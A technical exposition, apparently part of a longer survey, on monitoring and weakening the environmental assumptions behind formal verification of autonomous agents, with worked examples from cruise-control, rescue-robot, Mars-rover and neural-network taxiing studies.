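Excluding one pair of percepts always removes a quarter of the sets, which does not offset the doubling caused by one additional percept. Restrictions save much more when many percepts exclude each other. The satellite has eight `close_to` percepts, which can combine in 256 ways. If the satellite can be close to at most one position at a time, only nine of these combinations remain, and the total for all 31 percepts falls from 2.1 billion to about 75 million. An engineer might be able to prove this restriction from the abstraction engine's code, by showing that the engine always removes the old position before adding a new one, and then the restriction would need no monitor.

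### One expression for the model and the monitor

An engineer who writes the restricted environment and the monitor separately may give them different restrictions. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, avoid this by generating both from a single trace expression. A trace expression describes which sequences of events may occur. Here the events are the addition of a percept, the removal of a percept, and the agent's actions. The expressions use these operators:

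| Operator | Sequences it allows |
|---|---|
| e : T | an event of type e, followed by a sequence that T allows |
| S · T | a sequence from S, followed by one from T |
| S ∨ T | a sequence from either |
| S ∧ T | a sequence that both allow |
| S \| T | a sequence from each, interleaved in any order |
| e ≫ T | any sequence whose events of type e, taken alone, form a sequence from T |

An expression can refer to itself, so a few equations can describe infinite sequences. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, use three equations for the restriction that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. With more descriptive names, they are:

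```
Unsafe       = safe_on : Safe
             ∨ (safe_off ∨ accel_off) · Unsafe
Safe         = accel_on : Accelerating
             ∨ safe_off : Unsafe
             ∨ (safe_on ∨ accel_off) · Safe
Accelerating = accel_off : Safe
             ∨ (safe_on ∨ accel_on) · Accelerating
```

The events `safe_on` and `safe_off` add and remove the percept `safe`, and the other two do the same for `driver_accelerates`. The monitor, a Prolog program, starts with `Unsafe` and moves to a new expression after each event. It raises an alarm if the current expression has no branch for the event, as when `accel_on` occurs in `Unsafe`.

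For model checking, a translator lists every set of percepts that satisfies the restrictions and numbers the sets. The generated Java environment draws one of these numbers at random and supplies the corresponding set.

The 2018 paper's printed formula for choosing these sets is stricter than its description of the rule. The formula requires exactly one member of each excluded pair to be present, when it should also allow neither. Only four sets would then remain, and the driver would always be pressing exactly one pedal, so the agent would never accelerate by itself, because it does so only when the driver is pressing neither. This is probably a misprint, and the 2021 study uses an implication that avoids the problem. Readers can look up the rule in use in the environments generated for the first version of the experiment, which are included in a public data collection by Dennis, Fisher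 and colleagues (2018), *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*.

#### Where the two can still differ

The modelled environment supplies whole sets of percepts, but the monitor receives one event at a time. Suppose the driver is accelerating safely, then releases the accelerator just as the car in front brakes. The environment allows this change, since it can supply `safe` and `driver_accelerates` together and then neither. But the monitor accepts the change only if the abstraction engine removes `driver_accelerates` before `safe`. Otherwise, it raises a false alarm.

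A mismatch in the other direction is more dangerous because it produces no alarm. Trace expressions are hard to write, so the 2021 study adds a simpler language, EAASL, which a compiler translates into them. It has three kinds of constraint:

```
when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe
car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit
the action control_mast(open) causes curiosity to believe mast(open)
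```

The "before" constraint requires one percept to appear before another. If both first appear in the same update, in the right order, the monitor accepts them. But the printed environment code supplies the second percept only if an *earlier* set contained the first, so AJPF never checks how the agent responds when it first receives both together.

Ferrando and colleagues have not yet proved that the environment and the expression agree, and they leave this to future work. Their evidence so far is that an expression without restrictions led to the same number of states as an unstructured environment written by hand.

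### The cruise-control experiment

The researchers checked the property

□(B safe ⇒ □◇(B safe ∨ B braking)).

Once the car has believed that it is safe, it must keep returning to a state where it believes that it is safe or that it is braking. This requirement does not apply to runs on which the car never believes `safe`, so the check cannot reveal the earlier fault, in which the agent fails to brake if the driver switches it on too close to the car in front.

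*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), an extended abstract, gave the first results of the experiment. The full paper of the same year and the 2021 study each reported new runs.

| Version | Restrictions | Unstructured environment | Structured environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended abstract, 2018 | The driver accelerates only when it is safe, and never presses both pedals | 949 states, 18 min 55 s | 355 states, 4 min 45 s |
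| Full paper, 2018 | The same | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| 2021 study | The driver accelerates only when it is safe, and does so before the car reaches the speed limit | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |

In the full 2018 paper, the restrictions reduced the number of states to about a third and the time to about a quarter. Only the two results within a row are comparable, because the totals differ between versions even without restrictions.

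The second restriction in the 2021 study assumes, plausibly but wrongly, that the driver must have pressed the accelerator before the car reaches the speed limit. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a car must accelerate to reach the limit, but cruise control is designed to do this without the driver pressing the accelerator. The structured environment therefore leaves out the agent's normal use, in which it accelerates by itself until it receives `at_speed_limit`, and the monitor would raise an alarm on the first such journey. EAASL could instead require the agent to perform `accelerate` first, although this would exclude cars that are already at the limit when the driver switches the system on.

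The list of actions in the same specification is also incomplete. It names `accelerate` and `brake` but omits `maintain_speed`, which the agent can also perform. If the specification is taken literally, the monitor would reject this action too. A mistake in the specification can therefore cause an alarm even if the car and the driver are behaving normally.

#### A program that is correct only under the restriction

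The original agent can override the driver. It ignores the accelerator pedal when it is unsafe to accelerate, and brakes even if the driver is pressing that pedal. The researchers removed both restrictions on the driver, since many people think a vehicle should not override its driver.

The altered program violates the property in the unstructured environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. The property holds in the structured environment, because the driver there accelerates only when it is safe.

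Ferrando and colleagues then ran the altered program in a motorway simulator, where the driver could accelerate at any time and cause a crash. The monitor logged an error when the driver first accelerated in an unsafe situation. The error message contained the event and the current trace expression, which had no branch for that event. The researchers provoked this violation deliberately, so the test shows that the monitor can catch a broken assumption, but it doesn't measure how often real drivers would break it.

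### What the proof guarantees before an alarm

If a monitor has not raised an alarm, a safety property verified in the structured environment has held so far. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose there has been no alarm by moment t.
2. Every set of percepts the agent has received up to t then satisfies the restrictions, so the structured environment could have supplied the same sets.
3. The real run up to t is therefore the beginning of a run that AJPF has covered.
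4. A violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment. AJPF found no violation on any run, so none has happened by t.

The argument fails for liveness properties, because the promised event may not have happened yet when the monitor raises an alarm. The cruise-control property is a liveness property, so it does not guarantee that the car has started braking by the time the driver breaks the assumption.

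Step 2 requires the monitor to receive every change in the agent's percepts. It also requires the timing of these changes to match the generated environment, which chooses new percepts only when the agent acts or sleeps. The trace expression in the 2021 study does not check this timing, because it lets percepts and actions follow each other in any order.

The monitor can also check an assumption that would otherwise appear only in the list of inputs. Dennis and colleagues left thruster faults out of the simplest satellite check. If the trace expression also has no branch for `broken(x)`, the first fault report raises an alarm, and the operators know that the verification result no longer applies.

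### Assumptions a monitor can refute

A monitor has only the part of a run that has already happened, so it can decide some temporal formulas and not others.

| Assumption | Example | Can it be shown false in finite time? | Can it be shown true in finite time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| □p | The driver never presses both pedals | Yes | No |
| ◇p | The lifting robot eventually receives the message | No | Yes |
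| □(p ⇒ ◇q) | Every request for a plan eventually gets one | No | No |
| □(p ⇒ q within t seconds) | Every request gets a plan within a minute | Yes | No |

Ferrando and colleagues describe LTL₃, a logic that gives the verdict "inconclusive" when the events so far leave a formula undecided. Every verdict is inconclusive for assumptions of the form □(p ⇒ ◇q), such as PlanningSucceeds, AlwaysResponds and the delivery assumption for the rescue robots.

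An engineer can make such an assumption refutable by adding a deadline. The version with a deadline implies the original, so anything deduced from the original still follows. The deadline must be long enough to avoid false alarms and short enough for the system to respond. Results from a timed model can supply the deadline. For example, UPPAAL verified that joining a platoon takes at most 90 seconds, so a monitor could raise an alarm if a vehicle takes longer.

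#### Beliefs that do not match the facts

A monitor that receives only the agent's percepts cannot detect whether they are true. If the rescue robot's sensor has failed, the percept `human` never arrives, just as in an empty building. Similarly, if the cruise control software calculates the safe distance with the formula that lacks a term, it reports `safe` at a gap of 40 metres. The driver can then accelerate towards the car in front without breaking the restriction.

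The monitor needs a second source of information, such as another distance sensor. A disagreement shows that at least one source is wrong, though not which one. If both sources depend on the same faulty component, they may agree, in which case the monitor will miss the fault.

The software between the sensors and the monitor can also hide violations. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a program that uses satellite positions to calculate distance travelled. Each line of input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude. One version reads numbers one by one and ignores line breaks, and the other reads a line at a time. The monitor is inside the program, so it checks only the numbers the input library passes on.

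| Change in the input | Program that reads single numbers | Program that reads lines |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor adds an altitude to each line | It mistakes the altitude for the next time, and the monitor probably raises repeated alarms | It ignores the altitude, and its result is correct |
| The line breaks disappear | Its result is correct | It reads only the first position, its result is wrong, and there is no alarm |

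The silent error would be detectable if the input ended with the number of positions. In general, Sokolsky and colleagues suggest comparing the inputs the monitor accepts with those the original assumption allows. Any input that only the monitor accepts is a violation it will miss. They also verify in advance that no input that satisfies the assumption causes an alarm.

For an agent, the abstraction engine plays the same role as the input library. If it discards implausible sensor readings, a monitor that receives only percepts will not receive them either. Monitoring the raw data would avoid this, but the engineer would have to restate the assumption in terms of numbers.

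### A monitored rover in ROS

The 2021 study also applies the method to a simulated Curiosity rover in the Robot Operating System. A Gwendolen agent sends the rover between four waypoints and opens or closes its mast and arm. The agent and the robot exchange messages through the ROSBridge package.

The agent has eight percepts, which gives 256 possible sets of percepts, and AJPF ran out of memory in the unstructured environment. With nine constraints on the environment, it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. Two constraints rule out sets in which the mast, or the arm, is both open and closed, which leaves 144 sets. Three require the wheels, mast and arm to be ready before the rover completes a movement. The other four assume that commands to open or close the mast or arm always succeed.

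The verified property is that if the rover is patrolling waypoint A with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually be patrolling B with its mast closed and its arm open. This requires the wheels to report that they have completed their movements, but none of the nine constraints guarantees such a report. A run in which the wheels stop responding at A would appear to violate the property. Either the environment contains a further assumption, or the rover is never in the starting state during the check and the property is trivially true. An engineer could find out which by using AJPF to try to prove that the rover never reaches that state.

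#### An alarm that depends on the next event

To test the monitor, the researchers made the mast fail to open. After the command `control_mast(open)`, the trace expression allows only one relevant event, the percept `mast(open)`. The percept never arrived, but the monitor reported the violation only when the agent sent its next command, to turn the wheels.

The rover was therefore already acting on a false assumption when the alarm came. If the agent had waited for the mast before doing anything else, there might have been no alarm. The constraint can also cause false alarms, because it forbids any other action before the mast reports. An agent that sends its next command while the mast is still moving violates it even if the mast works. A deadline would better test whether the mast has failed, and a timed extension of trace expressions already exists.

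#### What the monitor costs

| | Cruise control | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to intercept and analyse an event | about 0.5 ms | about 0.68 ms |
| Effect on the memory use of the agent's process | almost none | no significant effect |

Ferrando and colleagues measured runs of up to about 500 events on a four-core Intel i7 processor. The time per event did not increase with the length of the run, because these trace expressions never grow during monitoring.

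These figures are averages, so they do not give the upper limit that a timing proof would need. The memory measurements exclude ROS and the simulator. The monitor receives its events from the Java code that connects the agent to ROSBridge, so the times do not include how long a message takes to arrive from the robot.

This monitor covers only what the agent exchanges with the robot. Checking messages between other nodes requires monitors that work on ROS topics, such as those generated from contracts in the ROS Contract Language. Those monitors check each node's guarantee, so when a node in a chain violates its guarantee, they can also show that the next node may be receiving inputs its proof does not cover.

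### Responding to an alarm

When an alarm occurs during testing, the engineers revise the restriction, generate a new environment, and run AJPF again. They repeat this until testing produces no more violations. After deployment, an alarm requires an immediate response. Dennis lists three options: recording the violation for later analysis, handing control to a human, or entering a fail-safe mode.

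Recording a violation is enough only if the violation is harmless. Pressing both pedals violates a restriction in the 2018 experiment, but the car may still respond correctly. Ferrando and colleagues leave to future work the problem of distinguishing dangerous violations from acceptable ones. An engineer could prepare to make this distinction by removing one restriction at a time and checking the agent again. If a safety property still holds without a restriction, breaking that restriction alone does not endanger the property.

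Handing control to the driver is a poor response to unsafe acceleration, since the driver broke the assumption. A better fallback might be the original agent, which satisfies the property in the unstructured environment. It would need the extra braking plan mentioned earlier, because the situation may already be unsafe when it takes over. It would also override the driver, which the altered program was meant to avoid.

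#### Whether there is enough time

In the earlier numerical example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and the gap stops being safe at 77.15 metres. If the driver accelerates at that gap and the leader brakes as hard as it can, the follower must start braking within one second to avoid a collision. If the driver first accelerates when the gap is down to 40 metres, the follower has only about 0.15 seconds.

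The monitor takes about half a millisecond of this, during which the car travels 1.5 centimetres. Most of the delay will come from measuring the distance, choosing a response and applying the brakes. An automatic response might be fast enough in both cases, but a driver who has to notice a warning and react would almost certainly be too late in the second.

#### Automated recovery

Some robots can look for a new way to complete their task after an assumption fails. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) consider a robot that must get from an assembly area to a loading area without entering the same region as an obstacle. The obstacle is on a walkway, so the robot plans to use an aisle. The specification assumes that the obstacle never moves, but it moves into the aisle before the robot leaves the assembly area.

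The recovery has four stages:

1. A monitor compares the situation before and after each step with the assumptions, and detects that the obstacle has moved.
2. The program relaxes the broken assumption to allow the movement it has just observed.
3. It tries to construct a new strategy that is guaranteed to complete the task under the relaxed assumption. In this case there is none, because the robot's only skill takes it through the aisle.
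4. A repair tool suggests a new skill, moving through the walkway, and the program constructs a strategy that uses it. If the tool finds no suitable skill, the program reports that it cannot recover.

In this situation, an earlier method by Wong and colleagues would prompt the user for a new assumption, that the obstacle repeatedly leaves the aisle, and the robot would then wait for the aisle to clear. A monitor could never refute that assumption. The method of Meng and Kress-Gazit instead adds to the robot's abilities and needs no such assumption about the environment.

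The demonstration used a mobile robot in a factory-like setting. The obstacle moved before the robot had set off, which left time to construct a new strategy. The method handles only violations of safety assumptions, and a suggested skill is useful only if the robot's controllers can carry it out.

The method constructs each new strategy from the specification, so the strategy is correct if the relaxed assumptions and skill descriptions are correct. A Gwendolen program whose plans have changed has no such guarantee, and AJPF would have to check it again. Checking the cruise control took more than eight minutes even in the structured environment, so for a car in traffic, engineers would have to write and verify the fallback plans before the journey.

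## Weakening and measuring the assumptions about the world

Some assumptions fail so often in normal use that a monitor reporting each failure would be pointless. For example, the proof about the rescue robot assumes that the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, which is false whenever the robot is travelling. An engineer can replace such an assumption with a weaker one, calculate the weakest one under which the system is still safe, or measure how often the original assumption holds.

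How much of the verification an engineer must repeat depends on what changes:

| Change | Model-checking result | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker assumption, used only in the deduction | still valid | try the proof again |
| Weaker assumption inside the checked formula | check again | still valid if it doesn't use the old assumption |
| Stronger assumption | still valid | still valid, but test the premises for contradictions |
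| Fewer restrictions on the percepts | check again | still valid if the agent has the same property |
| New or altered plan in the agent program | check again | still valid if the agent has the same property |
| New percept | list the inputs again, then check | still valid if the agent has the same property |

### A robot that records its move too early

Because the search robot by Dennis and colleagues records its new position before it moves, a realistic movement premise has to allow for the journey:

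□(B at(x,y) ⇒ ◇at(robot,x,y)) for every square (x,y).

If the robot believes it is in a square, it is there then or later. The other three premises stay the same: a robot that never believes it sees the human eventually believes it has visited every square, the robot believes it sees the human exactly when the two are together, and the human stays in one square (a,b). The conclusion, ◇(B human ∧ together), still follows:

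1. Suppose the robot never believes that it sees the human. By the search premise, there is a moment j at which it believes it is at (a,b).
2. By the new movement premise, there is a moment k ≥ j at which it really is at (a,b).
3. The human is still there at k, so the sensor premise implies that the robot believes at k that it sees the human. This contradicts the supposition.
4. The robot therefore believes at some moment that it sees the human. By the sensor premise, the two are together at that moment.

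AJPF does not have to run again. In the Logics Workbench, the engineer replaces one definition and repeats the proof:

```
weak_movement := G (ba00 -> F ar00) & ... & G (ba22 -> F ar22);
provable((mc_thm & correct_sensors & weak_movement & cond)
         -> F found_human);
```

Unlike the old premise, the new one also allows the robot to start without any belief about its position.

#### What the weaker premise no longer supports

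Whether the new premise is true depends on the program as well as the motors. Suppose `move_to` returns as soon as the motors receive the command. In its next reasoning cycle, the agent may record the new square as empty and send the motors somewhere else. If the motors drop the old destination, the robot never gets there, and the premise is false even though every component works.

If the motors store the destinations and visit them in order, the premise is true, but the robot can still fail. It could stand at (0,0) while the agent records all nine squares as empty, derives `area_empty` and achieves its goal `leave`. The motors then take the robot through the stored destinations until it meets the human. B human ∧ together is then true, as the theorem guarantees. But the plan that adds `found` requires the goal `leave`, which the agent no longer has, so the lifting robot never receives a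 message.

The old premise excluded this run because the robot could record a square as empty only while it was in that square. With the weaker premise, an engineer can still prove that the robot meets the human, but not that a square recorded as empty contains nobody.

A better repair is to change the program so that it records its position on arrival:

```
-at(X,Y),
move_to(X1,Y1),
*reached(X1,Y1),
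+at(X1,Y1);
```

The agent now waits for `reached(X1,Y1)`, a new percept from the position sensor. The engineer has to add this percept to the list of inputs and run AJPF again. Since a random environment may never send the percept, proving the search property now requires assuming that every move eventually produces it. That assumption concerns only the motors and the position sensor, so tests of those components can support it.

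### A sensor that reports late

The sensor premise is unrealistic too, because it requires the belief to appear and disappear at the same moments as the fact. A sensor that takes time to process its data might satisfy only these two conditions:

- □(together ⇒ ◇B human): if the robot and the human are together, a report arrives then or later.
- ¬B human W together: no report arrives before the two have met. (As before, p W q means that p remains true unless q becomes true.)

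The original conclusion no longer follows. Suppose the human is at (2,1), and the robot passes through that square and reaches (2,2) before the report arrives. The robot and the human are together at one moment, but the robot believes it sees the human only later, so the two conditions are never true at once. An engineer can still prove ◇together ∧ ◇B human.

Whether the report names the square can affect whether the person under the rubble gets help. In the printed program, the agent has already recorded (2,1) as empty when the report arrives. If the report names the square, the agent believes `human(2,1)`, but its plan for adding `found` tests only the square where it believes it is. It can then finish the search, derive `area_empty` and leave. If the report means only "a human is here", the agent adds `found` and sends the lifting robot to (2,2).

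To restore the original conclusion, the robot must stay in the square until the report arrives:

□(together ⇒ (together U (together ∧ B human))).

When this premise replaces the one about a later report, the proof has two cases. In the first, the robot never believes that it sees the human. It then reaches the human's square as before, and the new premise implies a report, which is a contradiction. In the second, the robot believes at some moment that it sees the human. The condition on early reports implies that the two met at or before that moment, and the new premise then implies that at some moment they are together and the robot believes it sees the human.

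The condition on early reports is necessary because the search premise covers only runs without a report. After a false alarm, nothing guarantees that the robot will visit the remaining squares.

The new premise depends on how long the sensor takes and how long the robot waits in each square. For example, it holds if the sensor takes at most two seconds and the robot waits three. AJPF cannot establish either figure, so both have to come from a timing analysis. Adding the wait also changes the agent program, so AJPF has to check the search property again.

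### Calculating the weakest assumption

Finding the right replacement by hand takes insight, and an engineer may choose one that is stronger than necessary. For components with finitely many states, a program can calculate the answer. The weakest assumption for a component M and a safety property P is the assumption A such that, for every other component N,

M ∥ N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A.

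Any stronger assumption would exclude some safe surroundings, and any weaker one would admit some unsafe ones.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to an experimental system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A conventional controller then chooses whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

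The network is too large and too poorly specified to verify, so the researchers put it and the camera in N. M contains the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion. They first checked that M is safe if every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and calculated which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe.

In the coarsest version, the aircraft is to the left of the line, near it or to the right, with boundaries about 2.7 metres from the line. Its heading is straight, left or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The printed model then reduces to seven reachable states:

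| Real state | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre, heading straight | no change | left, heading left | right, heading right |
| left, heading left | unsafe | unsafe | left, heading straight |
| left, heading straight | no change | unsafe | centre, heading right |
| centre, heading right | right, heading right | centre, heading straight | unsafe |
| right, heading right | unsafe | right, heading straight | unsafe |
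| right, heading straight | no change | centre, heading left | unsafe |
| centre, heading left | left, heading left | unsafe | centre, heading straight |

The aircraft starts in the top row. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Combine M with a machine that enters an error state when M violates the property. Here this gives the cells marked "unsafe".
2. Hide every action that the assumption may not mention. An assumption for monitoring the network may mention only its estimates, so the commands and the real positions become hidden steps.
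3. Work backwards from the error state through the hidden steps. If M can reach an error without another estimate, the network can no longer prevent it, so that state becomes an error too. An estimate that makes the controller turn left while the aircraft is heading left is therefore an error in itself.
4. Group together the states that the same sequence of estimates could have led to. If any state in a group is an error, treat the whole group as one.
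5. Add a harmless extra state for estimates that M never accepts at a given point, so that the assumption doesn't restrict them.
6. Delete the error state and every transition into it. The remaining machine is the weakest assumption.

The result has seven states, one for each row of the table, although M has 99. With 303 possible estimates, M has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The calculation took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

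The method gives no answer if it runs out of memory. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh, in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, describe an alternative that builds the assumption in rounds. A learning algorithm proposes an assumption, and a model checker tests whether M is safe under it and whether N satisfies it. If M is unsafe under it, the algorithm strengthens the assumption. If N violates the assumption, the tool checks whether the counterexample is a real violation of the property. If it isn't, the algorithm weakens the assumption. The process always terminates and produces usable approximations along the way.

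### Monitoring and testing the neural network

Nobody has proved that TaxiNet satisfies the calculated assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible. They propose instead using the assumption as a monitor that checks each estimate before the controller acts on it, and aborts if the estimate could lead to an unsafe state. They used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to confirm that, with this monitor, the modelled aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

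The monitor can interrupt the system often. The researchers ran the network on 11,108 images to measure how often it mistakes one state for another, then used PRISM to calculate the probability that the monitor aborts. This probability approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The published error rates and the table above give an abort probability of about 8% after two estimates and about 49% after ten. This calculation treats errors in successive images as independent, which is doubtful for a camera moving slowly along a taxiway. The model also doesn't cover what the aircraft does after an abort.

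The guarantee depends heavily on the motion model. The monitor can work out the aircraft's real position without receiving it, because the model starts in a known state and each command has only one possible outcome. If the camera froze on an image of the centre line, the network would keep reporting that the aircraft was on course, and the monitor would accept these reports forever. This is safe in the model, where an aircraft that goes straight from the centre stays there, but on a real taxiway a gust of wind could push it off the line.

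The algorithm can be used to work out the effect of a gust. Suppose that, because of a gust, going straight from the centre might also leave the aircraft left of the line and heading left. After one estimate of "centre, heading straight", the aircraft could be in either state. Turning right is the only command that is safe in both. It leads to "right, heading right" or "left, heading straight", and no command is safe in both, so the monitor would have to abort by the third estimate. Giving the monitor the real position from another sensor would avoid this, but the system uses the network because it may not have that information.

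#### Requirements for single images

If the assumption can also mention real positions, a second algorithm extracts a requirement for each one. When the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right, for example, the only safe command is to turn left. The network may therefore give any of the three estimates that lead to a left turn:

- right, heading right (the correct estimate)
- right, heading straight
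- centre, heading right

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a perception system that meets all such requirements also satisfies the weakest assumption. The requirements are stricter than the assumption, but a tester can check them on individual labelled images instead of sequences.

They are also more informative than ordinary accuracy. According to the published error rates, the network estimates this state correctly only about 31% of the time, but about 74% of its estimates lead to the safe command. The developers most need to reduce the remaining 26%. The researchers' industrial partner uses the requirements to help specify what the network must do.

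### Assumptions hidden in the model

A calculated assumption is the weakest only for the model the algorithm derived it from. Any assumption already built into that model won't appear in the result.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues encountered this with the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover. The Executive, which carries out the rover's plan, shares a variable with the condition checker, which checks conditions in the background. After the Executive reads the variable, the condition checker must not read it until the Executive has cleared it.

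The researchers generated a six-state assumption from a design model of the condition checker. Whenever the Executive acquires a lock and reads the variable, the assumption requires it to keep the lock until it has cleared the variable. The model of the Executive violated this assumption. If the variable referred to an irrelevant condition, the Executive waited for another event, and waiting automatically released the lock. Clearing the variable earlier fixed the error.

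The researchers then used Java PathFinder to check a Java version of the software. They drove the condition checker with a program that called its operations in any order, and abandoned every run that violated the generated assumption. The property should have held on the remaining runs, but it did not. At a developer's request, the design model had been built so that the Executive always holds the lock when it uses the variable, and the algorithm therefore left this condition out of the generated assumption. When the researchers added it as a second explicit assumption, the property held, and the Executive satisfied both assumptions.

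The model checker found the gap because the driver program lacked the design model's restriction. The equivalent for an agent program is to check it in an unstructured environment before relying on an assumption derived from a model.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, group the assumptions in their own proofs into three kinds: where the system starts, how it moves, and how its measurements relate to its true state. The same division helps to find unstated assumptions in the examples here:

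| Kind | Rescue robot | Taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent has not yet recorded any square as empty | The aircraft is on the line and heading straight |
| Motion | The human stays still, and the robot reaches each square | Every command has exactly one outcome |
| Measurement | The sensor reports the human without errors | None, because the estimates may be arbitrarily wrong |

The proof's four premises don't include the rescue robot's starting condition. That condition is part of the AJPF check, which begins with the agent's initial beliefs. If someone restarts the robot in a new building without clearing its old `empty` beliefs, the robot may skip squares or leave immediately, and the search premise is false.

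### Testing an abstraction formally

Several of these problems arise because a simple description does not match a more detailed one. "The robot moves to (2,2)" is a single step for the agent, but the wheels carry it out in many small movements. Bita Banihashemi, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance developed a formal test for whether two such descriptions match, using the situation calculus, a logic for describing actions and their effects.

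The test compares a high-level theory H with a low-level theory L. A mapping translates each statement in H into a formula of L, and each action in H into a program of low-level actions. For the rescue robot, `at(2,2)` could become "the robot's centre is within these coordinates", and `go(2,2)` could become a driving routine.

A model of a theory is one complete way the world could be if the theory is true. A model of H matches a model of L if two conditions hold:

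- At the start, each high-level statement is true exactly when its translation is true.
- If a high-level action is possible, so is some execution of its low-level program, and the reverse. Matching steps lead to states that match in the same way.

H is a *sound* abstraction of L if every model of L matches some model of H. It is a *complete* abstraction if every model of H matches some model of L.

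If H is sound, its predictions are true of the routines that carry out the robot's actions. Suppose H implies that `go(2,2)` is possible and that the robot is at (2,2) afterwards. Then the driving routine has at least one execution that finishes, and every execution that finishes leaves the robot at (2,2). If the wheels can slip so that the routine finishes with the robot at (2,1), H is not sound. The engineer can then allow for other outcomes in H or change the routine so that it finishes only when the robot has reached (2,2).

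Completeness concerns possibilities that exist only in H. If H allows the human to be in a square that L describes as solid concrete, no model of L matches that case. An attempt to prove in H that the robot finds the human might then fail because of that square, even though nobody can be there.

The random environments used with AJPF can meet a weaker condition than this, because a property of single runs only requires every real run to have a counterpart in the model. The matching condition also works in the other direction, from H to L, which an engineer needs to prove that the robot can carry out a high-level plan. Both directions require an accurate low-level theory, so engineers still need to measure the real wheels.

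### Assumptions that hold most of the time

Sensors are sometimes wrong, so Dennis and colleagues would like to prove theorems whose assumptions and conclusions hold a stated percentage of the time. In their example, the theorem would state that if sensor data and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state 97% of the time.

What follows from such figures depends on what "98% of the time" refers to. Suppose first that it refers to whole runs: the sensor assumption ψ₁ is true on at least 98% of runs, and so is the action assumption ψ₂. AJPF has proved φ on all runs, and a deduction shows that φ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ together imply the conclusion ξ. Then ξ can fail only on runs where ψ₁ or ψ₂ fails:

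P(ξ fails) ≤ P(ψ₁ fails) + P(ψ₂ fails) ≤ 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

The conclusion is therefore true on at least 96% of runs, whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent. Independence would raise the guarantee only to 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%. The 97% in the example would need more evidence, for instance that the sensors and actions often fail on the same runs, or that the agent copes with some of the failures. With ten assumptions that each hold on 98% of runs, the guarantee falls to 80%.

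A manufacturer is more likely to state the reliability of each reading. If each of 50 readings is correct with probability 0.98, the proportion of runs without any error depends on how the errors are related:

| Relation between errors | Runs without an error |
|---|---|
| All 50 readings are right or wrong together | 98% |
| Errors are independent | 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% |
| Every run has exactly one error | 0% |

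To guarantee that 98% of runs are free of errors whatever the relation, each reading may be wrong at most once in 2,500 times.

#### How a weaker premise improves the figure

Weakening an assumption can improve these figures without a better sensor. Suppose the rescue robot takes one reading in each of the nine squares, and each reading has a 0.98 probability of being correct, independently of the others. The original sensor premise holds only if all nine are correct, which happens on about 83% of runs.

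The proof requires only that the sensor give no false alarm before the robot reaches the human's square and that it detect the human there. If the human is equally likely to be in any square, the readings up to and including that square are all correct on about 91% of runs. If the program could recover from every false alarm, only the reading in the human's square would matter, and the figure would rise to 98%. Recovering from false alarms would require new plans and another check with AJPF.

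When errors affect what the agent does next, PRISM can calculate the probability from an exported model. Engineers usually estimate the probability of each percept from past runs, but these estimates do not carry over to a building with more dust, thicker rubble or different radio conditions.

### Combining the confidence of several monitors

Long-run percentages are little help in judging whether an assumption holds on the current run. While the system is operating, the monitors of Ruchkin and colleagues each give a confidence between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the monitor's assumption holds given the measurements so far. If a monitor is well calibrated, its assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where it gives a confidence of 0.8, for example.

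If the safety proof needs two assumptions, the system needs a single probability that both hold. Suppose the monitor for each assumption gives 0.7 and both monitors are perfectly calibrated. The probability that both assumptions hold could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how often they fail together. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.49, which is exact if the assumptions are independent. Averaging them gives 0.7, the highest possible value.

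The researchers compared several ways of combining two monitors on two systems with neural-network controllers: a simulated car that has to get up a hill, and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The table gives the average gap between the stated confidence and the observed frequency of safe outcomes, so lower values are better.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
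| Monitor 2 alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression on both monitors | 0.129 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian updating with both monitors | 0.328 | 0.140 |

For the car, the product is much better than either monitor alone. For the underwater vehicle, it is barely better than monitor 1, and the difference is well within the variation between test runs. Logistic regression does at least as well as the product in both cases, but it needs data recorded from both monitors together. To use the product, engineers can calibrate each monitor separately.

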